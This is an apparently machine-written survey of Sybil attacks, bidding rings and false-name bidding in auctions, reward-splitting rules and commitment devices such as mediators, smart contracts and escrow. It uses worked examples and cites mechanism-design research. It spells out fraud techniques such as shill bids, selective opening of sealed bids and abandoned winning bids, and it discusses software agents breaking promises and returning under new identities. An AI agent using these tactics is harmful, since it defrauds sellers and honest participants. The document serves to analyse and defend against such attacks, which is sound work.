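# Sybil attacks and bidding rings in multi-agent commitment and coordination schemes

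## Background: commitments, identities and bidding rings

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as several independent participants to gain an advantage. A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete and share the gain. Both are possible because the rules of auctions, votes, contracts and reward schemes usually treat each name as one independent party, and often nobody can check whether the parties are independent. The problem is older than artificial intelligence, but it becomes more pressing as software agents begin to trade and make agreements with each other.

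### Binding promises

Suppose two software agents work for different firms, and each holds data that the other could use. An agent that shares its data loses 1 unit, and the other agent gains 2. Each ends up with 2 units if both share and 1 unit if both withhold. If only one shares, it ends up with 0 and the other with 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation between language models.

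Withholding leaves an agent 1 unit better off than sharing, whatever the other agent does. This makes withholding a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player no matter what the others do. So both agents withhold, and both do worse than if both had shared. The outcome is also an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A promise to share would not help if either agent could break it later.

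Language models behave much as the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues told six models from 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points in this game and three others like it. All but the oldest made the uncooperative choice almost every time. The average payoff was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff when everybody does. It rose to about 0.70 when the models could hand their decision to a mediator, and to 0.80 when they could sign contracts with payments attached.

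Mediators and contracts are both commitment devices, meaning that they make a promised action binding and let others rely on it. A stock example of a commitment device, from *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, is the driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car. For cooperation, conditional promises are more useful. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates them with a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and is aggressive otherwise. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives. If both spouses do it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching because the other side's lawyer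 would then be aggressive.

Kalai and colleagues prove a far more general theorem. In any two-player game, a rich enough set of devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure against a hostile opponent. But the theorem takes the list of players as given, so it does not cover someone who secretly acts as both players.

A mediator is a party or program that collects participants' messages and acts or recommends actions for them. As Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define it, a mediator reliably follows a plan fixed in advance, but agents may always play for themselves instead. For the two agents with data, a suitable plan is to share on behalf of both if both delegate, and to withhold on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), a mediator and two agents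 learned by trial and error in a prisoner's dilemma. The mediator arrived at this plan, and the agents almost always committed to it. With three agents and a public good, the simplest version of the mediator did less well because two agents committed and the third took advantage of them.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that holds funds and executes its published rules automatically. *Introduction to smart contracts*, from Ethereum, one of the main blockchains, borrows Nick Szabo's comparison to a vending machine, where the right money and the right selection guarantee the snack. In the data example, the contract could take a deposit from each agent and move 2 units from an agent that withholds to a partner that shares. If the partner shares, withholding now brings 3 − 2 = 1, while sharing brings 2. If the partner withholds, sharing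 now brings 0 + 2 = 2, while withholding brings 1, so sharing has become the dominant strategy. The 2 units are a side payment, meaning money passed between participants outside the rules of the original game.

### Principals and identities

All of these devices deal with identities. An identity is a name, account, key or wallet that a scheme treats as one participant. For example, the mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested choose their actions based on how many players have delegated to them, and a smart contract pays accounts. The principal is the person, firm or AI agent that controls one or more identities and receives their gains. A Sybil is an extra identity run by a principal who already takes part under another.

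Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), drew the same distinction for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that know nothing of each other store files or run tasks for one another. Such networks guard against bad machines by giving the same job to several machines, which doesn't work if they are all one machine under different names. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, one party can always present several identities, except under conditions that no large system meets in practice.

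To a computer on a network, a stranger is only a source of messages. Two strangers can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. But a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass such a test under ten names. If the tests are not simultaneous, a party can pass one, free its machine and take the next under a new name, without limit. Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers does not help, because an attacker who controls enough identities to meet the vouching requirement can admit any number of others.

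Douceur also worked out that if a system tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities, and each faulty party can present *g* identities, then the system tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of faulty parties. For example, a network that tolerates one faulty identity in three tolerates only one faulty party in thirty if each faulty party has ten identities.

A system may rely on a trusted authority without its designers realizing it. For example, a network that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies on the body that assigns them. Douceur warned that an apparently unrelated change to the address system could remove the protection this provides.

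### Auctions and bidding rings

Auctions depend on their participants being independent. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to Ada, 8 to Ben and 3 to Cleo. If all three bid these amounts, Ada wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy here because a bidder's own bid determines only whether that bidder wins, while someone else's bid sets the price. If Ada bid 7 to save money, she would lose the item and her gain of 2. If Ben bid 11 to beat her, he would win and pay 10 for something worth 8 to him. Honest bidding by all three is therefore also an equilibrium, and the item goes to the person who values it most.

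That guarantee applies only to bidders acting alone. Suppose Ada and Ben agree beforehand that Ben will stay out of the auction. Ada now pays Cleo's bid of 3 and gains 7, which is 5 more than before. She can give Ben half of the extra 5 as a side payment, so both gain at the seller's expense. Ada and Ben have formed a bidding ring, which has its own commitment problem because Ben must trust Ada to pay him after the auction.

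Ada pays Ben not to bid, even though he would have lost the auction anyway. Where anyone can open an account, people therefore have a reason to invent bidders and collect money for keeping them out of the auction. Mazorra and Della Penna study bidding rings under these conditions in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023). They call a setting permissionless if anyone can create an identity without a gatekeeper's approval.

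### Splitting and merging

A Sybil attack is a form of splitting, in which one principal appears as many, and a bidding ring is the opposite, a form of merging in which many principals act as one. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) use both terms in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, which deals with votes where each player has a weight and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. Suppose three players each have weight 2 and the quota is 6. Everyone's agreement is necessary, so each player has a third of the power. If one of them splits into two players of weight 1, all four players are necessary, so each has a quarter of the power and the splitter holds half. With a quota of 5, the same split reduces the splitter's share from a third to a sixth on the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one. With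 a quota of 4, the share does not change.

Whether splitting pays thus depends on the rule, and the same goes for merging. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, define resistance to each for the reward that a blockchain pays to its miners, the participants who contribute computing power. A rule is Sybil-proof if a miner who divides its power among several accounts never receives more in total than it would have received under one. A rule is collusion-proof if miners who pool their power in one account never receive more than the sum of what they would have received separately. (Chen and colleagues also define weaker versions, which restrict how the pool may share its proceeds.)

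Three of the rules they discuss show that a rule can have one of the two properties without the other. In the table, 4 units of computing power compete for a reward of 1 against a single rival with 4 units.

| Reward in proportion to | Share of the 4 units under one name | Combined share under four names of 1 unit each | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1/2 | 1/2 | Neither |
| The square of power | 1/2 | 1/5 | Merging |
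| The square root of power | 1/2 | 2/3 | Splitting |

A designer worried only about fake accounts might choose the squares rule and find that the miners have combined into one large pool. Choosing square roots to discourage large pools would pay people to open more accounts.

*On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) distinguishes colluders, who generally have different preferences over the outcome and are usually studied in a fixed population, from Sybils, which are new participants with aligned preferences. Members of a ring have to bargain over their gains and guard against cheating by one another, whereas a single principal with ten accounts does not. Distance can also keep a ring small. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) treats protection against groups below a certain size as sufficient in practice, because participants far apart in a network find it hard to collude. But an observer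 cannot tell from the bids alone whether ten accounts that bid in step belong to one principal or to ten who have made a deal.

### Why software agents make both easier

Much research on cooperation between AI agents sets these difficulties aside. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that the field often tacitly assumes that agents have a trusted central mediator and that commitments will hold. Most of these researchers work at blockchain organisations, and their evidence comes mainly from blockchain trading. There, whoever sets the order of transactions sees them before they take effect, can simulate the result, and can insert their own trade just before or after someone else's. The supposedly neutral mediator is therefore a player with an informational advantage, who might also take bribes. Sun and colleagues add that a commitment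 can execute faithfully and still go wrong if the information fed into it is false. The number of independent parties who have signed up is one example of such information.

They briefly argue that checking identities is an impractical remedy because agents and bots are more susceptible to Sybil attacks than people are. Their paper is a call for research and they offer no measurements to support this claim, so it depends on the reasons behind it, which are fairly strong.

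*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, puts the marginal cost of a new agent identity near zero and notes that an attacker can start thousands of agents with a program. People who want to collude must find willing partners, but an attacker can copy agents, and according to *AI Identity* (2026), a Sybil attack by agents needs only enough computing power. One credential can serve hundreds of running copies at once, so even a valid identity does not reveal how many agents are using it.

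Copies of an agent can also follow one plan. A person who runs twenty accounts by hand has to keep twenty stories consistent, which a program can do easily. Software makes merging easier as well as splitting. Agents that belong to different principals but run the same model may act alike with little discussion. The tools that let strangers keep an honest bargain, such as smart contracts, can also enforce a ring's side payments, which members of a human ring would have to take on trust.

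Finally, the authority that Douceur thought necessary is mostly missing. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find that there may be no party on the open internet with the standing to issue identities to agents in general. A commercial platform can register its own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues point out that, under such conditions, an agent that breaks one agreement can enter the next under a different identity.

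## How extra identities let an agent escape its own commitments

A promise binds a principal only as long as the identity that made it is worth keeping. A smart contract can seize the deposit in one account, and a marketplace can ban one name, but the same principal may have other accounts and names. Technical standards for trade between agents do not prevent this. ERC-8004, which developers proposed for Ethereum in August 2025, gives each agent a lasting token to which customers can attach feedback. But as Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent*, nothing ties the token to a person or firm accountable for the agent's conduct.

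### Defaulting and returning under a new name

The simplest escape is to break a promise, drop the name and come back as a stranger. Let *g* be what the agent gains now by breaking the promise, *c* the cost of a new identity, and *L* the value of the lost reputation, meaning the future income under the old name minus the future income under a new one. Default pays if

*g* > *c* + *L*.

For software agents *c* is close to zero, so whether an agent gains by breaking a commitment depends almost entirely on *L*. In the data-sharing example, an agent that withholds while its partner shares gets 3 units instead of 2, so *g* is 1. If strangers treat a new name as well as an old one, *L* is zero and the agent can withhold in every round by changing its name.

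Economists use the term whitewashing for escaping a bad reputation by starting again under a new identity. People have done this since the first online forums. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in a support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banned her. She was last heard of in a third group, where she said she was dying of AIDS.

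In their model, a large number of players are randomly paired in each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Players can see the full history of their opponent's name. In every round, a fraction α of the players is permanently replaced by newcomers. If names are permanent, full cooperation is an equilibrium, sustained by the rule of cooperating with everyone except players who broke the rule in the previous round. This fails if players can change names at will, because a defector can return under a new name and receive the cooperation given to newcomers.

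Putting newcomers at a disadvantage does work. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects just often enough that nobody wants to be new again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round, the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α) instead of 1. This is about 0.95 when a tenth leave and 0.86 when a quarter leave, so the loss is larger in a market where participants come and go quickly.

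Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which established players exploit newcomers. Established players must be enough better off than newcomers to deter default, and exploitation creates this difference with the least waste because part of the newcomer's loss becomes the established player's gain. Starting every newcomer on small stakes wastes more. Threatening to end all cooperation after a single defection would spare newcomers in theory, but one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

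Honest newcomers bear the burden because nobody can tell them from cheats returning under new names. Friedman and Resnick found examples of this in practice. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, and traders of *Magic* playing cards required the person without a reputation to send a card first.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy players may shut out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick preferred an intermediary that certifies at most one pseudonym per person in each arena, signing it cryptographically without learning what it is. Players who choose a certified pseudonym show that they cannot escape its record by switching to another certified one, and full cooperation becomes possible again. The intermediary must still be able to recognise each person, so it is a version of the trusted authority that Douceur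 thought necessary.

The gain from default is fixed in this model, but in a market it grows with reputation, because customers entrust more business to an agent with a good record. Gatta and colleagues build their model around this growing gain. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money it holds and starts again with almost no reputation.

In their simulations, the fee is 6% of the money entrusted to the agent, a defaulting agent can keep 70% of it, and a new start costs 5 units on a scale where the most reputable agent handles 100 units per period. The agent values income next period at 90% of income now. If reputations change so slowly that an honest agent's business stays constant, an agent that handles 10 units earns 0.6 per period, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in total. Default would bring it 7 − 5 = 2 and a little income under the new name,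 so it stays honest. An agent that handles 100 units has an honest business worth 60, but it could gain 70 − 5 = 65 by defaulting. With the income under the new name included, default becomes more profitable than honesty above about 45 units, so a better reputation makes an agent less trustworthy in this example.

This reversal depends on how much the agent values future income. If it values next period's income at 95% instead of 90%, the large agent's honest business is worth 120 and default is no longer profitable. A deposit that the agent forfeits on default also helps deter it, but ties up honest agents' capital and, in the model, lowers the quality of the service they choose to provide.

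Gatta and colleagues give each agent one identity at a time and leave multiple identities for later work. Multiple identities would make default more attractive, because a principal who has quietly built up a second identity does not have to start again from almost nothing after defaulting, so *L* is smaller.

### Sealing many bids and opening only the useful ones

A principal can also exploit the freedom to leave a promise unfulfilled without publicly breaking a rule, for example in a sealed-bid auction on a blockchain. Each bidder first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the bid and prevents the bidder from changing it. Once all the commitments are in, the bidders reveal their bids.

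Suppose a seller runs a second-price auction this way and receives two honest bids, 10 and 6. Before anyone opens an envelope, the seller adds five bids of its own under invented names: 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12. After the honest bidders open theirs, the seller opens 7, 8 and 9 and abandons 11 and 12. The bidder who offered 10 still wins but pays 9 instead of 6.

Each envelope bound the seller to the bid inside, so it could not change the 11 to a 9. But it did not need to, because it had prepared a range of bids and could choose which to open after seeing the honest ones. If it had had to open all five, the fake bid of 12 would have won and the seller would have been left with the item.

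An auction cannot easily impose that obligation. If it waits until every envelope is open, anyone can block it by submitting a bid and disappearing. If it restarts, the seller already knows what the honest bidders are willing to pay. If it ignores unopened bids, it allows the trick just described. Some cryptographic protocols can recover a missing participant's input, but many of them need an honest majority, which a seller can prevent by inventing thousands of bidders.

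Some sellers use fake identities to bid on their own goods. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) cites an estimate that these fake bidders made up about 9% of the bidders in a sample of eBay Motors auctions and bid on 22% of the listings.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, work out which auctions are safe from such a seller. They assume the seller talks to each bidder privately and may break the rules in any way that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation for what they see. For example, someone who bids $100 in a second-price auction and has to pay $99 cannot rule out that another person bid $99. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged an elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot. An auction is credible if no undetectable deviation earns the seller more than following the rules.

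Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction designed to maximise revenue, in which only the winner pays, can have at most two of three properties: it is credible, it needs only one sealed bid from each bidder, and honest bidding is a dominant strategy. A second-price auction is not credible. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, which the seller cannot exaggerate, so the auction is credible, but bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid. In an ascending auction, where the price rises until one bidder remains, honest bidding is safe and the seller has little use for fake rivals, since the last real bidder might quit. However, the auction can take many rounds. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible if the seller has private information about her own costs.

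Online advertising auctions must finish in milliseconds, so they can't use many rounds. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) therefore returns to sealed bids and fines anyone who doesn't open theirs, with the fine going to the winner. In the paper's smallest example, there is one real buyer, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and ties go to the buyer. An honest seller can earn 1 on average. A dishonest seller can seal a fake bid of 2, then open it if the buyer bids 2 and abandon it if the buyer bids 1. This earns the seller 2 or 1, which is 1.5 on average. With a fine of 1, the same strategy earns 2 or 0, which averages 1, the same as honest selling.

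The size of the fine needed depends on how often very high values occur. In the best case, the distribution of values has a monotone hazard rate, and a fine equal to the reserve price (the minimum price that maximises the seller's revenue) is enough for any number of bidders. A monotone hazard rate means that among bidders whose value is at least *v*, the density of values at *v* never falls as *v* rises. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all meet this condition.

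For example, if values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 5, the best reserve price is also 5, so the seller pays a fine of 5 for each unopened envelope. In the auction with honest bids of 10 and 6, the seller collects 9 but pays 10 for abandoning two envelopes, whereas an honest seller would have collected 6. A seller who had sealed only a 9 would have collected 9 without a fine, but only because 9 happened to fall between the two honest bids. If the seller can't abandon it, a fake bid of 9 acts as a secret reserve price of 9, and the seller loses the sale whenever the highest honest bid is lower. On average, the seller does better with the reserve price of 5.

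Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, give a short proof. It uses the virtual value of a bidder,

φ(*v*) = *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*),

where *F*(*v*) is the probability that a value is at most *v*, and *f*(*v*) is the density at *v*. A classic theorem by Roger Myerson states that the expected revenue of an auction with honest bidding equals the winner's expected virtual value, and the optimal auction makes this as large as possible. Now fix the seller's fake bids. If a bidder would win with all of them open, abandoning one can only lower the price and incur a fine. If the bidder would lose, the seller has to abandon at least one fake bid to make the sale. It then receives at most *v* and loses at least the reserve price *r*. Under a monotone hazard rate, *v* − *r* is never more than φ(*v*) for values above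 *r*, so the sale brings no more than its virtual value. Cheating cannot beat the optimal auction. Ganesh and Zhang also prove that no smaller deposit is enough for this whole class of distributions.

The fines become very large when the distribution of values has a heavier tail. Ferreira and Weinberg consider distributions whose virtual value rises by at least α for every unit of value, where an α of 1 is the monotone hazard rate condition. For an α between 0 and 1 and several bidders, no fine is guaranteed to remove the whole gain from cheating, but a large enough fine makes the gain as small as desired. The fine in their proof grows quickly with the number of bids. With an α of one half, ten bids and a tolerance of 5%, it is 32,000 times the reserve price.

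Under some distributions of buyers' values, no fine deters the seller from using fake bids. Suppose the probability that a buyer's value exceeds *x* is 1/*x*. Every fixed price of 1 or more then brings in 1 on average, because doubling the price halves the chance of a sale. A seller who seals *n* fake bids, each far above the last, can open only the ones that don't exceed the buyer's bid and collect almost 1 on average from each, or nearly *n* in total. The seller pays fines only if the buyer's bid exceeds the lowest fake one, so setting that one high enough makes the expected fines negligible, however large each fine is.

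Private communication causes part of the difficulty, because it lets a seller show different envelopes to different bidders or ask some to open theirs early. On a public ledger everyone sees the same envelopes, and Ganesh and Zhang prove that deposits are then enough for any α above zero, though they must be much larger than under a monotone hazard rate. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) covers the remaining distributions with an ascending auction in which a bidder's deposit increases the longer they stay.

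*Sealed-bid Auctions on Blockchain with Timed Commitment Outsourcing* (2024) notes that an honest bidder could lose a deposit because miners can keep the bidder's opening message off the blockchain. It favours timed commitments, which anyone can open with enough computation. A bid can then be opened even if its bidder abandons it, but somebody has to pay for the computing.

### Winning under several names and withdrawing some

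Even when every bid is open, a winner can refuse to pay. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (Guo and Conitzer, 2012) shows how a bidder can profit from this by using two names. Items A and B are for sale. Dora bids 4 for the pair, Emil bids 2 for B, and Finn wants only A, which is worth 1 to him. The auction uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to several items. It picks the combination of bids with the highest total and charges each winner the amount by which their presence reduces the value the others receive. If everyone is honest, Dora's 4 beats the combined 3 from Emil and Finn, so she wins both items and pays 3.

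Finn now enters under two names. The first bids 1 for A and the second bids 4 for B, so together they beat Dora by 5 to 4. The first name pays nothing for A, since the other bids are worth 4 with or without it. The second wins B and owes more than Finn's whole gain, but Finn abandons that name and never pays. He has A for free, B remains unsold, and the seller's revenue has fallen from 3 to zero. The total value of the items to the people who end up with them has fallen from 4 to 1.

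If Finn had to honour both bids, no combination of false names would help him. Ordinary false-name-proofness, under which nobody gains by using more than one identity, is too weak if bidders can withdraw their bids. Guo and Conitzer define a stronger standard, false-name-proofness with withdrawal, under which one honest bid under one name is best even for a bidder who can submit several bids and withdraw some after seeing the result. A rule meets this standard exactly when it is false-name-proof and no honest bidder gains when another bidder joins. The auction above fails the second condition because Finn's first identity gains 1 when his second joins.

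Under a mild technical condition, no false-name-proof auction of *m* items can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the value of an ideal allocation. If the auction must also withstand withdrawals, the limit falls to 1/*m*. For ten items, this lowers the limit from about 18% to 10%.

Guo and Conitzer considered two simpler remedies, requiring a deposit and rerunning the auction without the defaulter, and found problems with both. A small deposit may not deter withdrawal, while a large one may keep out bidders who would sell assets to pay for an item they had won, but not merely to enter the auction. Rerunning the auction would allow selective opening with ordinary bids instead of sealed ones, because a bidder could enter under many names, learn from the result roughly what the others had bid, and withdraw every bid except the most profitable one.

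### Triggering other people's pledges

An agent can also use extra identities to trigger other people's promises. Suppose a group wants to build a shared resource, and each unit of money paid in is worth 0.15 units to every member. Nobody would pay alone, because a contribution of 1 returns only 0.15 to the contributor. But if eleven members pay 1 each, each receives 1.65, a net gain of 0.65. So each of them signs a conditional pledge: "I contribute if ten others do."

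Six honest members sign. An attacker who will also use the resource signs under five names, which brings the count to eleven and meets everyone's condition. The contract collects 1 unit from each honest account, but the other five are empty. The resource receives 6 units and is worth 0.90 to each user, so each honest member loses 0.10 and the attacker gains 0.90 without contributing. The condition was meant to protect the honest members from this outcome, but it failed because it counted names instead of distinct agents.

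Escrow prevents the attacker from escaping its pledges, because a pledge counts only once its unit is deposited in a contract. If 11 units arrive by the deadline, the contract pays them into the resource. Otherwise, it returns them. To trigger the honest pledges, the attacker has to deposit 5 units for a benefit of 1.65, a net loss of 3.35. The honest members gain the 0.65 they expected.

With escrow, the pledge means "I contribute 1 unit if others contribute 10". Five accounts with 1 unit each have the same effect as one account with 5 units, so an agent gains nothing by creating extra accounts.

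Escrow makes fake pledges costly only if the money really leaves the principal who pays it. The money must therefore stay locked until the contract's outcome is settled. If pledgers can withdraw earlier, an attacker can deposit 5 units, wait for the others to commit and take the deposit back, much as Finn did. The attacker must also not receive the pool. A promoter who collects all 11 units can put in 5 under false names, trigger the six honest pledges and get the 5 back along with the other 6.

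Some conditions concern people rather than money. If someone promises to rely on a piece of software once ten others have checked it independently, ten deposits do not show that ten parties checked it. Escrow for services has a similar weakness. Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from February 2026 that Gatta and colleagues describe, a client deposits the payment for a job, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. This prevents the client from disappearing without paying, but if the evaluator is another identity of the provider, the provider can approve its own work.

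## How extra identities change prices and shares

A principal can profit from extra identities even if all of them keep their promises. This can happen when a rule divides money according to the number of participants or bases one bidder's price on the other bids.

### Rewards split by headcount

Suppose a scheme divides a reward *R* equally among all the identities that sign up. A principal fields *x* identities, everyone else together fields *y*, and each identity costs *c*. The principal's payoff is

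*U*(*x*, *y*) = *Rx*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*.

In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra and Della Penna give an example in which a reward of 10 is split equally among all identities and each identity costs 0.1. Against three honest participants, a principal earns 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4 with one identity and 20/5 − 0.2 = 3.8 with two. The principal earns the most, 6.84 in total, with 14 identities, which reduces each honest participant's payoff from 2.40 to 0.49.

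The other principals can do the same. In the equilibrium that Mazorra and Della Penna find for *n* principals, each uses about *R*(*n* − 1)/(*cn*²) identities. With four principals this comes to 18.75, so each randomises between 18 and 19. Each still receives a quarter of the reward on average, because the extra identities cancel out. But together they spend about 7.5 of the 10 units on identities and keep only 2.5, whereas they would have kept 9.6 if each had signed up once. In general, the participants' total welfare falls to the order of *R*/*n*, so ten principals would keep about 1 unit out of 10.

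The cost *c* does not appear in *R*/*n*. If identities cost 0.05 instead of 0.1, each principal fields twice as many and spends the same amount. If they are free, the game has no equilibrium at all, because one more identity always brings a larger share. (The loss falls on the participants. If somebody collects the 7.5 units as registration fees, the money has only changed hands.)

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes a lottery in which a seller sets a fixed price for one item and draws the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it. No group of bidders can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them, but a bidder who enters under five names has five chances of winning.

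When a cost is split equally by headcount, using extra names can save someone money even though each name has to pay a share, because the shares may become small enough for other people to join. Suppose a database costs 12 to build and is worth 13 to Gita and 3.50 each to Hugo and Ines. A common rule divides the cost equally, drops anyone who is unwilling to pay their share, and divides it again among those who remain. Three equal shares would be 4 each, so Hugo and Ines drop out and Gita pays the whole 12. If Gita instead signs up under two names and offers 3 under each, the four shares are 3 each, everyone accepts, and Gita pays 6 in total.

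Mazorra and Della Penna use a similar example to show that three well-known rules for sharing costs are not Sybil-proof. In this instance, the extra identities break the rule's assumptions but leave nobody worse off. Gita saves 6, and Hugo and Ines each pay 3 for something worth 3.50.

### False names in auctions of several items

In a second-price auction for one item, a bidder gains nothing from using extra names, because a second bid can only raise the price the bidder pays. But extra names can help when the seller offers several items and accepts bids on combinations of them.

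The auction in which Finn bid under two names used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges winners for the harm they do to the other bidders. Written out, each winner pays

(the highest total the other bids could reach without this winner) − (the total the other bids reach now).

This makes honesty a dominant strategy for a bidder with one name.

An attacker and a rival are bidding on two items. The rival bids 7 for the pair and nothing for either item alone, while the attacker values the pair at 6. If the attacker bids honestly, the rival wins and pays 6. If the attacker instead enters under two names and bids 7 for a different item under each, the two bids total 14 and beat the rival's 7.

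The auctioneer calculates the first name's payment by leaving out its bid. The others' winning bids would then total 7, whether the rival gets both items or the second name gets its item. With the first name present, the others' winning bids also total 7, because the second name wins its item. The first name therefore pays 7 − 7 = 0, and by the same calculation so does the second. The attacker gets both items for nothing and gains 6. The seller's revenue drops from 6 to zero, and the items go to the bidder who values them less.

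Either bid alone would have stopped the rival from winning the pair. The payment rule charges each winner only for harm that would disappear if that winner left, so neither name pays for harm that the other would cause anyway. Unlike Finn, who had to abandon one of his winning bids, this attacker can honour both.

An attacker can lower its payment by using extra identities without overstating the value of anything. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival bids 12 for the pair. Under one name, the bidder wins both items and pays 12. If the bidder instead submits two honest bids of 7 under separate names, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10.

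These attacks depend on rivals for whom the items are complements, meaning that the items are worth more together than separately. A rival who wants the pair or nothing loses as much from missing one item as from missing both, so neither name is charged for a loss the other would have caused anyway. Using two names instead raises the buyer's payment when two rivals each want one of two identical items and bid 5 and 4. A buyer who takes both items under one name pays 9, the total value the rivals lose. Under two names, the buyer pays 5 for each item, or 10 in total, because the bid of 5 would win if either name left.

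Yokoo and colleagues prove that VCG is false-name-proof if a group of newcomers never adds more to the total value when more bidders are already present. This holds if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder stop wanting another. An example is a sale of identical units where each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2006) gives a condition on the rivals alone. A bidder cannot gain from using false names if the rivals, treated as one large bidder, never value an item more when they already hold others. Having each rival meet this condition separately is not enough.

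An auction that withstands false names may still be open to collusion. In another example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values two items at 10 and 9, a second values them at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. False names do not help anyone in this auction. If both bid honestly, each wins their favourite item, pays 8 and gains 2. But if both pretend to want only their favourite, they no longer compete, so each pays nothing and gains 10.

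### When false-name bids pay

The attacker who bid 7 under each name was certain to gain only because it knew the rival's bid. If the rival had bid 13 for the pair, each name would have won and paid 13 − 7 = 6, so the attacker would have paid 12 for items worth 6. If two rivals had each bid 5 for a different single item, the attacker would have paid 10. *Optimal Shill Bidding in the VCG Mechanism* (Sher, 2009) works out the cheapest way to win a package with several identities for a bidder who knows the opponents' combined bid. Most bidders in a sealed-bid auction have to guess what their opponents will bid.

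*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) studies the gamble of bidding under several names in an auction of two identical items, where each bidder wants either one item or the pair. Suppose the attacker values the pair at 1 and bids 0.5 for one item under each of two names. If the only rival bids 0.8 for the pair, the attacker pays 0.6 in total, instead of the 0.8 it would pay with an honest bid. If the rival instead bids 0.4 for a single item, each name pays 0.4, so the attacker pays 0.8 instead of 0.4.

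The attacker can do better by bidding 0.8 or more under each name. Against the rival who wants the pair, the attacker then pays nothing under either name, saving 0.8. Against the rival who wants one item, the attacker still loses 0.4. The attack now breaks even when rivals who want one item are twice as common as rivals who want the pair.

Gafni and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for an auction with two bidders. If the probability that a bidder wants only one item is at least two thirds, honest bidding under one name is an equilibrium for any distribution of values per item, as long as that distribution is the same for bidders who want one item and those who want more. If bidders who want one item tend to value it much less than the others do, an attack can be profitable even when almost everyone wants a single item.

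With three or more bidders, no such general threshold exists. Suppose an attacker wants one item, worth 1, and faces two rivals who value each item at 0.6. If both rivals want the pair, the best rival bid is 1.2 and an honest bid of 1 loses. If the attacker adds a second name that bids 0.5 for the other item, the two bids reach 1.5 and win. They cost 0.7 and 0.2, so the attacker pays 0.9 for an item worth 1 and has no use for the second. If at least one rival wants a single item, the extra bid loses and doesn't change the price. The attack therefore never hurts and sometimes helps, however rare it is for both rivals to want the pair. (The full proof also allows for a small chance of other values, since a false bid of 0.5 would look odd if everybody's value were 0.6.)

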